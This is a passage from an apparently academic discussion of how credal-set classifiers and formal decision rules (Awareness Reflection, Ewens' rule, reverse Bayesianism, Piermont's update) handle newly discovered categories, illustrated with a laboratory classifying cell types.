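This reason has little force for a classifier, which has no point of view to describe. Its designers want probabilities that are safe to act on, and they usually know that the list may be incomplete. De Canson's objection therefore applies more clearly to the three-output classifier than to a person. A decision rule that uses the classifier's credal sets will accept a bet of any size on "A, B or C", though no one in the laboratory would. The objection does not apply when the list is complete, as in recognising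 the ten digits on forms that contain nothing else.

### Expecting to discover something

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule, Awareness Reflection, for the probability of a catch-all. If someone expects to learn of new possibilities, and expects nothing else to change or distort her judgement, her current probabilities should equal the average of those she expects to have afterwards. In their example, a person deciding whether to go to the beach gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some weather she has not thought of 0.2. If she expects to give this weather 0.3 on average once she has identified it, she should raise its probability to 0.3 now. Someone who violates the rule could accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

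The laboratory could use the same rule. If earlier audits suggest that a thorough review would assign 0.5% of cells to new types, the catch-all should already have a probability of about 0.005. The count-based upper bound of 0.002 is then too low. The formula cannot use the audits, because its only inputs are s and the counts of labelled cells.

Some older formulas do learn from past discoveries. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a person who samples objects one at a time and cannot describe any kind before meeting it. She can still form beliefs about whether the next object will be new. Schipper identifies the patterns of choice that correspond to a rule from statistics, under which the probability of a new kind after T objects of k different kinds is

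(a × k + θ) / (T + θ).

The parameter θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start. The parameter a, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much each discovery makes her expect another. With a = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability of a new type is 0.0025 for a laboratory that has found three types among 1,000 cells, and 0.021 for one that has found 40 among 1,000. The count-based interval for a catch-all is [0, 0.002] in both cases.

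The two approaches are closely related. Setting a to 0 gives the rule θ/(T + θ), which Warren Ewens introduced in population genetics in 1972. If θ varies between 0 and 2, this rule produces the same range as the count-based catch-all with s = 2. A designer could therefore let both a and θ vary to get a credal set that widens after frequent discoveries. Such a set would represent the expectation that the list is incomplete, which the sets of ordinary credal predictors cannot do. It would still ignore the cell's features, and the history of discoveries would have to come from labels that let technicians record something new.

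### After the discovery

A haematologist later identifies type D, and the laboratory adds it to the list. Reverse Bayesianism, one proposal for updating beliefs in such cases, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If A was twice as probable as B before the discovery, it should be twice as probable afterwards. This is reasonable if D cells are new arrivals. But if technicians had been labelling D cells as Bs, the discovery should lower the probability of B relative to A. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of rationality fixes how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

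A weaker requirement does not fully determine the new beliefs. In an example from *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021), a patient assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three diseases, A, B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out one of them. The patient never had a probability for that variant, so he has to decide how much of C's 1/4 to give it. If he gives it half, his new probability of A is 4/7, or 0.57. A is always twice as probable as B, but depending on the split, the probability of A ranges from 0.5 to 0.67, B from 0.25 to 0.33, and the remaining variant of C from 0 to 0.25.

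Piermont has the patient choose one of these distributions, but together they form a credal set, a line segment in the triangle. The imprecision comes from the discovery, not from a shortage of data or disagreement among models. If what the patient learns splits every possibility he had in mind, Piermont's rule permits almost any new probabilities, as long as events that had probability zero still have probability zero.

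Schipper describes an economic model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2021) in which newly discovered events are ambiguous at first and become less so with learning. A count-based credal classifier can reproduce this pattern, but only if its designer chooses carefully which labels to count. If the laboratory adds D to the list and keeps counting its 1,000 old labels, the interval for D starts at [0, 0.002], as if technicians had been looking for D all along. If it estimates the share of D cells only from labels made after the discovery, the interval starts at [0, 1] and narrows to a width of 0.04 after 50 cells.

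The laboratory can still use the old labels to estimate the proportions of A, B and C among cells of those three types. Using them only for that purpose amounts to reverse Bayesianism, so it is safe only if few of the old B cells were really Ds. For a neural network, the laboratory would add a fourth output and retrain. Neither the credal wrapper nor relative likelihood has a rule for relating the new credal sets to the old ones, so someone has to re-examine the old B cells and decide which labels to keep.
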